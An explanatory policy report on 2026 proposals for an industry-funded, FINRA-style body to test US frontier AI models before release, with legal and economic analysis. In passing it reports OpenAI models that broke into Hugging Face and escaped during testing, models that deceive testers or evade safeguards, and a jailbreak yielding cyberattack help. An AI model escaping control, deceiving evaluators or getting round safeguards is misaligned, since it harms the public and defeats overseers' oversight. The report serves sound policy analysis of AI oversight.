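The security concerns may well have been real. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the export controls, but they acknowledge that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, a hostile user could gain a real advantage against fragile financial systems and infrastructure. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the worry about foreign access. According to Zhou, the company says in it that its export compliance measures have not always worked, that it has voluntarily disclosed violations, and that outsiders have got around its controls. A sudden danger can justify acting before a rule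 exists, but it is a much weaker reason for having no public criteria almost six months later.

China already requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment. Opponents of formal rules often say that regulation would let China get ahead, but more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers still release new ones rapidly. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

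The number of filings supports that conclusion, but it covers only the models that passed review. It does not show how long the reviews took, how many models failed, or whether developers could predict the result. The Chinese process also enforces content controls, which is very different from measuring how well a model can hack. Chinese companies have moved quickly despite compulsory filing, but that does not mean the regulator's decisions are predictable.

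## The proposals for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA

In the summer of 2026, several leaders of the US AI industry backed a plan to have a private body test frontier models, with the industry paying and the government supervising. They cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers, as a model. A law student had proposed the idea for AI in April. Google published a version in June, and the head of its AI laboratory published another in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government.

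### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has governed financial markets through SROs since 1934. Congress has since set up similar bodies for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

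A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, whereas a company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, and so which exchange's rules to follow. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's governors to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with an industry member, and 10 industry governors.

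FINRA drafts its own rules, and the SEC has the final say. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the public then has 60 days to comment while the SEC decides whether to reverse it. A substantial change needs public comment and the SEC's approval before it takes effect. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely uses this power.

FINRA enforces the rules by monitoring its members, examining their records and investigating suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court, whereas Anthropic had no such series of appeals available in June.

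### One FINRA rule from draft to enforcement

FINRA's rule on "restricted" firms, which covers brokerages with a long record of misconduct, went through every stage of this process. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2019 and filed a revised text with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC invited more comments, and FINRA amended the text again. The SEC approved the rule in July 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2022.

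Each year, FINRA counts the disciplinary findings, customer complaints and similar events on the records of a firm and its brokers, and compares the totals with thresholds for firms of that size. A firm above the thresholds gets one chance to get below them by reducing its staff. The firm can also argue that FINRA should not restrict it. If FINRA disagrees, it can require the firm to deposit money in an account with limits on withdrawals, and the firm can ask for a hearing.

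A brokerage can work out in advance whether it is likely to exceed the thresholds, and it knows what will happen if it does. Whether FINRA applied the rule firmly enough is another matter. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities-litigation firms, found that FINRA did not label a single firm as restricted in the first year, although by SLCG's own analysis of public records at least 13 deserved it, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

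The rule's history also weakens one of the main arguments for copying FINRA, that it can change its rules quickly. Thomas says a wholesale revision of a FINRA rule often takes a few months, but this one took more than two years from first draft to approval, including eight months after the formal filing. Several generations of frontier models can come out in that time, so an AI standards body would have to make most of its changes through the faster procedure for minor ones.

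### Thomas's proposal

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first of these AI proposals in the legal publication Lawfare on April 29, about six weeks before the Anthropic order. Thomas mainly wanted to address competition between developers. A company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by being careful, and regulation would also become more predictable as a by-product.

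Under this plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The thresholds might be based on computing power, revenue or research spending. Thomas suggested building the SRO out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI. Each member would pay fees and have a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

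Thomas gave an example of how a rule might work. A model scores above a threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must then run specified further tests before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to improve its safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. The supervising agency can go to court itself if the SRO fails to act.

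By July 30, when Thomas published a more detailed design, the idea had reached the White House. Thomas had changed several features:

- Developers would elect the industry members of the board instead of having one seat each, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups.
- The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget.
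- The supervisor would grow out of CAISI and could stay in the Commerce Department.
- Membership would start with developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The supervisor, not the SRO, would update that figure and later replace it with a test of capability, because existing members would have an interest in drawing the line to suit themselves.

Minor rule changes would also take longer under the July design. In April, Thomas wanted changes such as updated benchmarks to take effect at once, as they do at FINRA. In July, Thomas wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because constitutional doctrine does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval.

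### Google's FARO

Google published its white paper on June 25, the day before OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, according to *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* by Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs. Google called its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It cited as precedents FINRA, the state bar associations that regulate lawyers, and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

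Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes a FARO that would begin by checking companies' procedures. Each developer of a frontier model would publish its own safety framework, setting out the risk levels that trigger extra safeguards and how it protects its model weights. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed that framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves might come later, once the FARO had adopted common benchmarks and technical standards.

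This arrangement would be very predictable for developers at first, because each would write the standard its auditor applied. It would be much less useful to a government worried about a particular model. Anthropic could have followed its own framework fully in June and still released a model with the flaw Amazon found. The auditors would also report confidentially, and only after the company had a chance to correct any problems, so other developers would learn little from the results.

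Google did not make clear how much of this would be compulsory. Its paper compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but Walker described the audits as "voluntary" when announcing the proposal.

The paper also says that the FARO would "complement – but not supplant" the government's early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Walker likewise said in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier and Walker, 2026) that Google was not suggesting a replacement for tests by classified agencies and the national laboratories. A developer would therefore have to deal with both the FARO and the review under Trump's June 2 order.

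### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

In a personal essay published on July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for testing the models themselves from the start. He said the government's improvised action against Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had spent months briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and wanted the standards body to be running before the end of the year.

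In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the Standards Body choose benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Any laboratory with such a model would be asked to share new ones for review up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, while models below the frontier would be exempt.

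The body would test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Industry would provide most of the money. Axios reported that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, as well as representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Thomas thought the board needed good judgement and political skill more than scientific eminence, because technical staff would write the tests.

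Hassabis said the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the danger became serious enough. A developer might then have to delay its next model even if its current one had passed every test. Hassabis did not specify what would trigger a slowdown.

### Who supported the idea

Hassabis's essay quickly drew praise, including from rivals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box also endorsed it, Kahn reported. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, also named the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Ashton Kutcher as supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful". Elon Musk was noncommittal, calling it "certainly a good starting point for discussions".

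David Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft of Trump's order, said the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. This suggests that some supporters saw the body chiefly as a way to avoid direct regulation. Kahn similarly thought the design suited Trump's politics because it would start out voluntary, keep some distance from the government and cost taxpayers nothing.

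According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the three leading laboratories, Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under one national system that could limit access to models judged too dangerous. They disagreed about who should hold that power. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration.

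Some support came from outside the AI labs. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article published through George Washington University Law School, argues that AI policy should supply "predictable compliance baselines". It expects industry bodies to become a main source of these baselines because Congress is slow, recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened federal agencies, and AI policy changes with each president. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) backed the idea a year after the Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable.

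Others thought the proposal was too weak or would serve the companies that wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory. In September, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

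### The Treasury plan and what became of it

In a July 17 story carried by Claims Journal, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who said the White House was considering a plan that Bessent had helped develop. The plan would create a new regulator that reports to the SEC, as FINRA does. The sources said White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it.

The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and Silicon Valley companies, which were frustrated by the administration's inconsistency. Both would have had a larger part in setting safety standards, so AI developers would have written rules alongside some of their biggest customers. Officials worked faster after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which set off a fall in AI-related shares. Bloomberg could not establish what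 tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, or what exactly the SEC would do.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order for an SRO covering companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. Progress had reportedly stalled by August 28 (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). At that point the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

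The companies went ahead without the order. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article also reported that there was no consensus on how to proceed and that Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". Two weeks later, the White House promoted a voluntary pact. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that the pact had raised questions about enforcement.

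Trump does not appear to have signed the draft order by early December 2026, and no public record shows that he formally rejected it. Hassabis's target of a working body by the end of the year therefore looks out of reach, at least for a body with government authority.

### How the proposals compare

| | Thomas (July version) | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
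| Members | US developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of frontier models, using the same figure at first | Laboratories whose models reach set benchmark scores | Producers of state-of-the-art models, according to the draft order |
| Funding | Charge on suppliers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Board | Independent majority; developers elect the industry members | Mix of independent and industry members | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported |
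| Supervising agency | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | A federal body, not named | SEC |
| What it checks | Models, and how companies develop them | Company procedures first, models later | Models | Unclear |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Not stated | Yes, once the tests become compulsory | Not reported |
| Legal basis | New statute | Not stated | Not stated | Executive order |

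The choice of supervisor affects how many officials a developer would have to satisfy. Thomas points out that the SEC knows more than anyone about overseeing SROs, but lacks the technical expertise and security arrangements to judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the SEC supervised the body, CAISI and the NSA would probably still have to do much of the sensitive testing. CAISI already has some of the expertise, but in July it was poorly placed to take on more work. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months in the job.

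An executive order could set up only a voluntary body, and Thomas accepts that compulsory membership needs a statute. As a temporary substitute, Thomas proposes that Trump use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust suits. The group would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them.

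### A model's passage through Hassabis's process

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on May 1, and Hassabis's Standards Body is already running. The developer first measures the model against the published benchmarks. If the scores fall below the frontier thresholds, it can release the model without a review. If they are higher, the model counts as Frontier-class. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, so whether a model needs a review could change while the developer is preparing it.

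The developer hands over the model on April 1. The body's staff test whether it can help with hacking or biological weapons, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters. They also watch for attempts to deceive them or bypass safety restrictions. In the early years, the developer would know roughly what to expect, because AI laboratories would help develop the tests. Later, the body would write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model just to pass them.

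In the third week, the testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to help with a cyberattack, much as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The next step depends on whether the scheme is still voluntary.

As long as the Standards Body cannot block a release, a developer whose model has a flaw can fix it, delay the release or go ahead on May 1 regardless. But federal agencies have helped with the testing, so officials may well know about the flaw, and the Commerce Department could act on it under its existing powers. A careful developer would therefore want to know the government's view as well as the Standards Body's.

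Once the scheme is compulsory, a model that fails cannot go on sale in the United States until it passes. Hassabis does not say how serious a flaw must be for a model to fail, so someone would still have to decide whether a narrow jailbreak was enough, which is what Anthropic and the government argued about in June. A published severity scale, like the one Anthropic has been drafting with other companies, would help with that decision.

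Hassabis also sets no deadline for the body's decision. The 30 days are how far before release a developer hands over its model. If a model fails on May 1, and the developer then needs ten days to fix it and the body 30 more to retest it, its release moves to June 10. A second failure would delay it further.

A developer that thought the body had made a mistake would have no stated way to appeal. Thomas's July design does provide one. The developer and the SRO's enforcement staff would first try to settle the dispute, aiming to fix the problem rather than punish anyone. If that failed and the case went to a formal decision, the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Thomas sets no deadlines for these stages, so a developer with a model waiting for release might make the change the SRO wanted rather than spend months trying to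 win an appeal.

A model might instead pass the body's tests and turn out to have a dangerous flaw days after going on sale. Anthropic was in this position in June. Hassabis says only that laboratories would work with the body to address "critical post-release vulnerabilities". His proposal does not say who could order the model's withdrawal or what the developer could do before that.

### Which uncertainties would remain

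Published benchmarks would do the most to clarify which models the government expects to review, since the threshold is currently classified. Under any of the three published proposals, a developer could check its own model against a public threshold, though Google and Thomas would initially base it on computing power, a crude measure of danger.

Developers would be less sure whether a model would pass. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by the NSA's former chief AI officer, warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, the uncertainty in test results goes unreported, and a certificate may not hold after the developer changes the model. Some findings may also have to be classified, so a developer might learn that its model had failed without learning exactly why.

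A fixed review period is worth much less to developers if they cannot predict the result. The hypothetical developer in the earlier cost example lost $1 million for each day of delay, plus $40 million in advance spending if it missed a launch date it had booked. A known 30-day review cost it $30 million, assuming its model would pass.

If one model in three fails and needs another 30 days, a developer that has booked its launch for the end of the first review has a one-in-three chance of losing another $70 million. This adds $23.3 million to its expected cost, bringing the total to $53.3 million. That is more than the $43.3 million it expected to lose when officials held back one model in three for 90 days without any regular review. The formal system would be cheaper only if the chance of failing were below about 19%.

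Developers could probably get below that figure if they knew what the tests measured and what score they needed. The body could publish both, along with sample tasks, and keep the actual tasks secret, much as examination boards do. Thomas's example of a biological-weapons rule works roughly this way, because a high score leads to a known set of further tests instead of an immediate ban.

None of the published proposals clearly provides for a single reviewer, which would also spare developers the kind of disagreement between agencies that OpenAI ran into in June. Google wants the government's own review to continue, and Hassabis would share the testing with federal agencies. Thomas would let the supervising agency enforce the rules itself if the SRO did not. This may be sensible for security, but developers would still have to satisfy more than one body.

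Export controls remain the largest uncertainty. None of the published proposals would stop the Commerce Department from sending another developer the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic. Hassabis does not mention export controls. Thomas says a formal regime would replace the improvised approach of June, but the July design does not limit Commerce's existing powers over exports.

A public test result would make such a letter harder to justify, since officials would have to explain why they were restricting a model that had passed, but it would not make the letter unlawful. According to Anthropic, official approval did not protect Fable 5. Approval from a private body would give a developer no more legal protection than official approval does.

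These bodies also would not test for the danger Lutnick cited in June, that foreign military-intelligence users might get hold of a model. Benchmarks can measure how much a model would help a hacker, but they can't identify customers who secretly work for a foreign government. A model could therefore pass every test and still raise the concern that led to the June order.

Trump could direct the Commerce Department not to restrict approved models, but he or a later president could withdraw that instruction at any time. Congress could offer firmer protection in a law creating the standards body. The law could allow export controls on an approved model only when new evidence emerged, and require Commerce to show the developer that evidence and hear its reply. Officials would presumably want an exception for emergencies, and the more broadly Congress defined an emergency, the weaker the protection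 would be.

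## Whether the FINRA model is lawful and would work for AI

FINRA is fighting lawsuits that challenge its legality, and an AI regulator built the same way would face similar suits. Brokers argue that Congress cannot hand law enforcement to a private company, and racehorse owners have made much the same argument against a newer regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA has won most of its cases so far. Even if courts upheld an AI version, critics doubt that it could stay independent of the companies funding it, treat smaller developers fairly, or measure danger well enough to give consistent results.

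### The constitutional limits on private regulators

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may use a private body's help but may not give it governmental power without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and their workers negotiated wages and hours that bound smaller mines. It objected to giving such power to people whose interests are often "adverse to the interests of others in the same business". Four years later, the Court upheld an amended law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

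The Court applied the same test in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company estimates the costs of a fund that subsidises telecommunications, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set what each carrier pays. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the figures. The justices held that it was enough that the private recommendations had no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency could therefore approve nearly everything an AI standards body proposed, as long as the agency had the power to refuse.

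Opponents of FINRA also rely on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint anyone who holds a continuing federal office with significant authority. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm, Morgan (2026) argued in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers. On that view, an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would be unlawful however well Congress designed it.

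Courts have mostly avoided the Appointments Clause issue by treating such bodies as private. But in a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court held that a nominally private corporation counts as part of the government when Congress created it by statute to pursue governmental aims and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Letting the president choose most of an AI body's board could help keep it independent of the industry, but it would make an Appointments Clause challenge more likely to succeed unless the appointments followed the constitutional procedure.

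### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the main case against FINRA. In 2019 FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' money. A FINRA panel ruled against Alpine in March 2022, barred it permanently, ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million, and issued a cease-and-desist order. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and that October it also sued. While the appeal was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

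In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The judges singled out expulsion because it would force the firm to close its securities business, which a later victory at the SEC could not undo, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. They did not decide the Appointments Clause claim. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, writing that FINRA was probably a private entity exercising significant executive authority, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024).

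FINRA then changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion waits for SEC review. Alpine appealed to the Supreme Court, and the Trump administration urged the Court not to take the case, arguing only that it was at too early a stage. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* pointed out that the administration did not defend FINRA's structure. The Court declined to hear the appeal in June 2025. A year later the administration was drafting plans for a FINRA-style AI regulator.

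On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the case. She held that the Appointments Clause does not apply to FINRA because it is private, and that FINRA is lawful because it "is subordinate to the SEC". Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that her court had no jurisdiction over Alpine's jury-trial claim, which the firm would have to take directly to an appeals court. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and more suits are under way. In a separate case, the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court in Ohio, ruled for FINRA but raised doubts about jury trials, as InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reported.

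Because the SEC does not automatically review lesser sanctions, people can lose years to a penalty that is later overturned. An appeal within FINRA usually pauses a penalty, but an appeal to the SEC does not unless the SEC agrees to a pause. *Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, describes the case of Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA had barred for life. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019, and the bar stayed in force until the SEC set it aside in December 2023, more than four years later. If an AI developer had to wait that long to sell a model, there would be no demand for it by the time the appeal succeeded.

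### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. At first the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law and existing rules. When people objected to the authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the rules. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that this gave the private body more power over the rules than the agency had. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change or abolish the authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. The three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have accepted that part of it.

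The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* on June 11 that the authority can investigate, search, fine and sue people without asking the FTC. The FTC can overturn a fine later, but by then the authority has already enforced the law, and some people will have settled to avoid the cost of fighting. Judge Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines afterwards. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law, reasoning that officials can review sanctions and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission before bringing a case.

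The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not necessarily threaten FINRA. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the court noted that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and cancel its registration, but the FTC has no such powers over the horseracing authority. The court has put its ruling on hold while the authority seeks Supreme Court review. The federal government has also asked the justices to reverse the ruling, and the petitions were still pending on September 8.

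| Design feature | How courts have treated it | What an AI law would need |
|---|---|---|
| Agency can reject or rewrite any rule | The Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing authority's rule-making without it and upheld it once Congress added it | Federal approval of every binding test and threshold |
| Agency reviews the harshest sanctions before they take effect | The D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine without it | A federal decision before the body can force a model off the market |
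| Agency controls investigations and charges | The Fifth Circuit requires it; the Sixth Circuit is satisfied if the agency could impose it by rule | Federal permission before the body formally charges a developer, to be safe |
| Agency can enforce the rules itself and remove directors | The Fifth Circuit treated this as a difference between FINRA and the horseracing authority | A supervisor with its own investigators and lawyers |

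In the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, a private body could keep a model off the market by failing it, before any government official reviewed the case. Courts might see this as less serious than expulsion, since the developer can fix the model and try again. But a few months' delay can erase a model's whole lead over its rivals, and no later ruling could restore it. The law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a failed test kept a model off the market only after a federal agency confirmed the result.

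### Why a compulsory body would probably need a statute

A voluntary body raises few of these problems, because developers can ignore its decisions. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy noted in the Washington Examiner that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. He suggested that an AI body could also start out voluntary, and that any compulsory version should expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

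An executive order cannot make membership compulsory. The nondelegation cases also require a private body to be subordinate to an agency that has the final say, so an agency must hold the power first. No agency clearly has power over AI releases. CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot block a release. The SEC's authority over self-regulatory organizations comes from securities law. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but not sales to Americans. Congress would have to give an agency power over AI releases before a private body could help exercise it.

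A statute could also protect the companies from antitrust suits. Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, and rivals that agree among themselves to delay products normally risk being sued.

Such a body needs supervision to be lawful, but that supervision could make it slow. The Cato Institute traced how this happened in the securities industry. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation proved too weak, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or review many more rules and penalties. An AI body might likewise end up with most of a federal agency's procedures and delays.

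Cato would divide the work among several private evaluators, each specialising in particular risks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supervise those that test for hacking risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would supervise those that test for biological dangers. Only federal officials could block a model. Congress would set deadlines for their decisions and specify whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards while it appealed. The deadlines would help developers a great deal, but the division by risk would help them much less because a frontier model is general-purpose and would need approval from every evaluator.

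### Whether the body could be independent of the companies that fund it

FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so most of them contribute only a small share of its budget. An AI body might begin with half a dozen members. Each would supply a large share of its budget, and in a voluntary scheme any of them could leave.

The body would also compete with its members for staff, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Excluding people with ties to the industry would make hiring harder. Kahn reported that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

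Even with thousands of members, FINRA attracts complaints that it is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. Fines of that size would matter even less to a leading AI company such as Anthropic, which takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes at its third-quarter rate. An AI body would therefore depend on its power to delay releases, which is also the power courts would scrutinize most closely.

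Two of FINRA's worst failures came to light around the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage FINRA and its predecessor had examined for years, confessed to running an enormous fraud. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of selling about $8 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee set up by FINRA's board found in 2009 that the regulator had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005.

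This was partly because FINRA had authority over only some of what these firms did. Examiners doubted that they had power over Stanford's certificates, which an offshore bank issued, and FINRA said that Madoff's investment-advice business was outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that tested models only before release would have a similar gap in its oversight. It could miss incidents during a developer's own testing, which is when the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped.

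Industry funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the SEC failed too. Its inspector general reported that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 but did not uncover the fraud. The SEC also ran a voluntary programme to supervise the parent companies of the big investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. After both collapsed, its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". The programme resembles the early stage of Hassabis's plan more closely than FINRA does, because it involved a few rich firms that could withdraw at any time.

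Supporters of an AI body can point to safeguards that FINRA lacks, such as Thomas's charge on computing power. Rivals also have a reason to report one another, because a company that skips a test gets to market first. But half a dozen companies that meet regularly could just as easily collude. An independent majority on the board makes that harder and also helps the body in court. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the horseracing authority let interested parties regulate their competitors, after the trial judge found no proof that its directors had such an interest. Executives of AI companies would plainly have such an interest when voting on a rival's model.

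### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

The leading laboratories could write rules that suit how they already work. A company with hundreds of safety staff can meet a new testing requirement much more easily than one with 20 employees. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepted a limited role for self-regulation but warned against a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense.

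FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007, and its membership has since fallen by more than a third. The decline is weak evidence that regulation drove firms out, because the financial crisis, mergers and the falling price of trading all hurt small brokerages in the same period. FINRA reserves three of its ten industry board seats for small firms, and an AI body could do the same.

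All three published proposals would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups for now. The protection will shrink if the threshold stays at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because more companies will be able to afford that much computing as prices fall. Whoever adjusts the threshold will decide which firms have to pay for testing. Hoefer and Thomas both want to keep that decision away from the members.

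How the body divides its costs also matters. The horseracing authority based its charges on prize money until April 2026, when a federal judge ruled the formula arbitrary in a suit brought by the racetrack company Churchill Downs. A flat fee per model would burden small AI developers most. A fee based on revenue would avoid that problem, but the body would then depend on its largest members for most of its income.

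Open-weight developers cannot control their models after release, and no fee schedule can fix that. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on computers they control, so they can add a filter, watch for suspicious accounts or withdraw a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule requiring developers to fix a jailbreak within a week of discovery would inconvenience closed-model developers, but open-weight developers could not comply with it. Closed-model developers could support such a rule sincerely and still gain from the burden it puts on their competitors.

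One safety argument for being stricter with open models is that a mistaken release can't be undone. The body could partly answer the objection by judging what an open model adds to those already available, and by testing it with its safeguards removed.

### Whether the tests are good enough

FINRA can often check compliance with arithmetic. For example, a brokerage must hold a minimum amount of liquid capital, and its accountants can calculate the figure from the same books FINRA's examiners will use. The industry has also had since the 1930s to argue over what the rules mean. Brokerages still want clearer enforcement, and in July 2026 FINRA seemed open to outside recommendations that would give them more transparency, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

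Tests of dangerous AI capabilities have no such history, and two competent testers can get different results. A model's score depends on the instructions and tools testers give it, how many attempts they allow and how much computing power they use. That may be why Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed about how much GPT-5.6 Sol had improved at hacking.

Chance adds to the problem. The UK institute ran its simulated corporate attack ten times on each model. Suppose an AI body used a similar test and failed any model that completed the attack in five or more of ten attempts. A model that completes the attack 40% of the time in the long run ought to pass, but it would fail about 37% of such tests.

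In the earlier example of a developer that books its launch in advance, a regular review was cheaper than the improvised system only if the chance of failing was below about 19%. To make its chance of failing this test that low, the developer would have to reduce its model's true success rate to about 32%, well below the official limit of 50%. It would probably do so by blocking more requests, including harmless ones.

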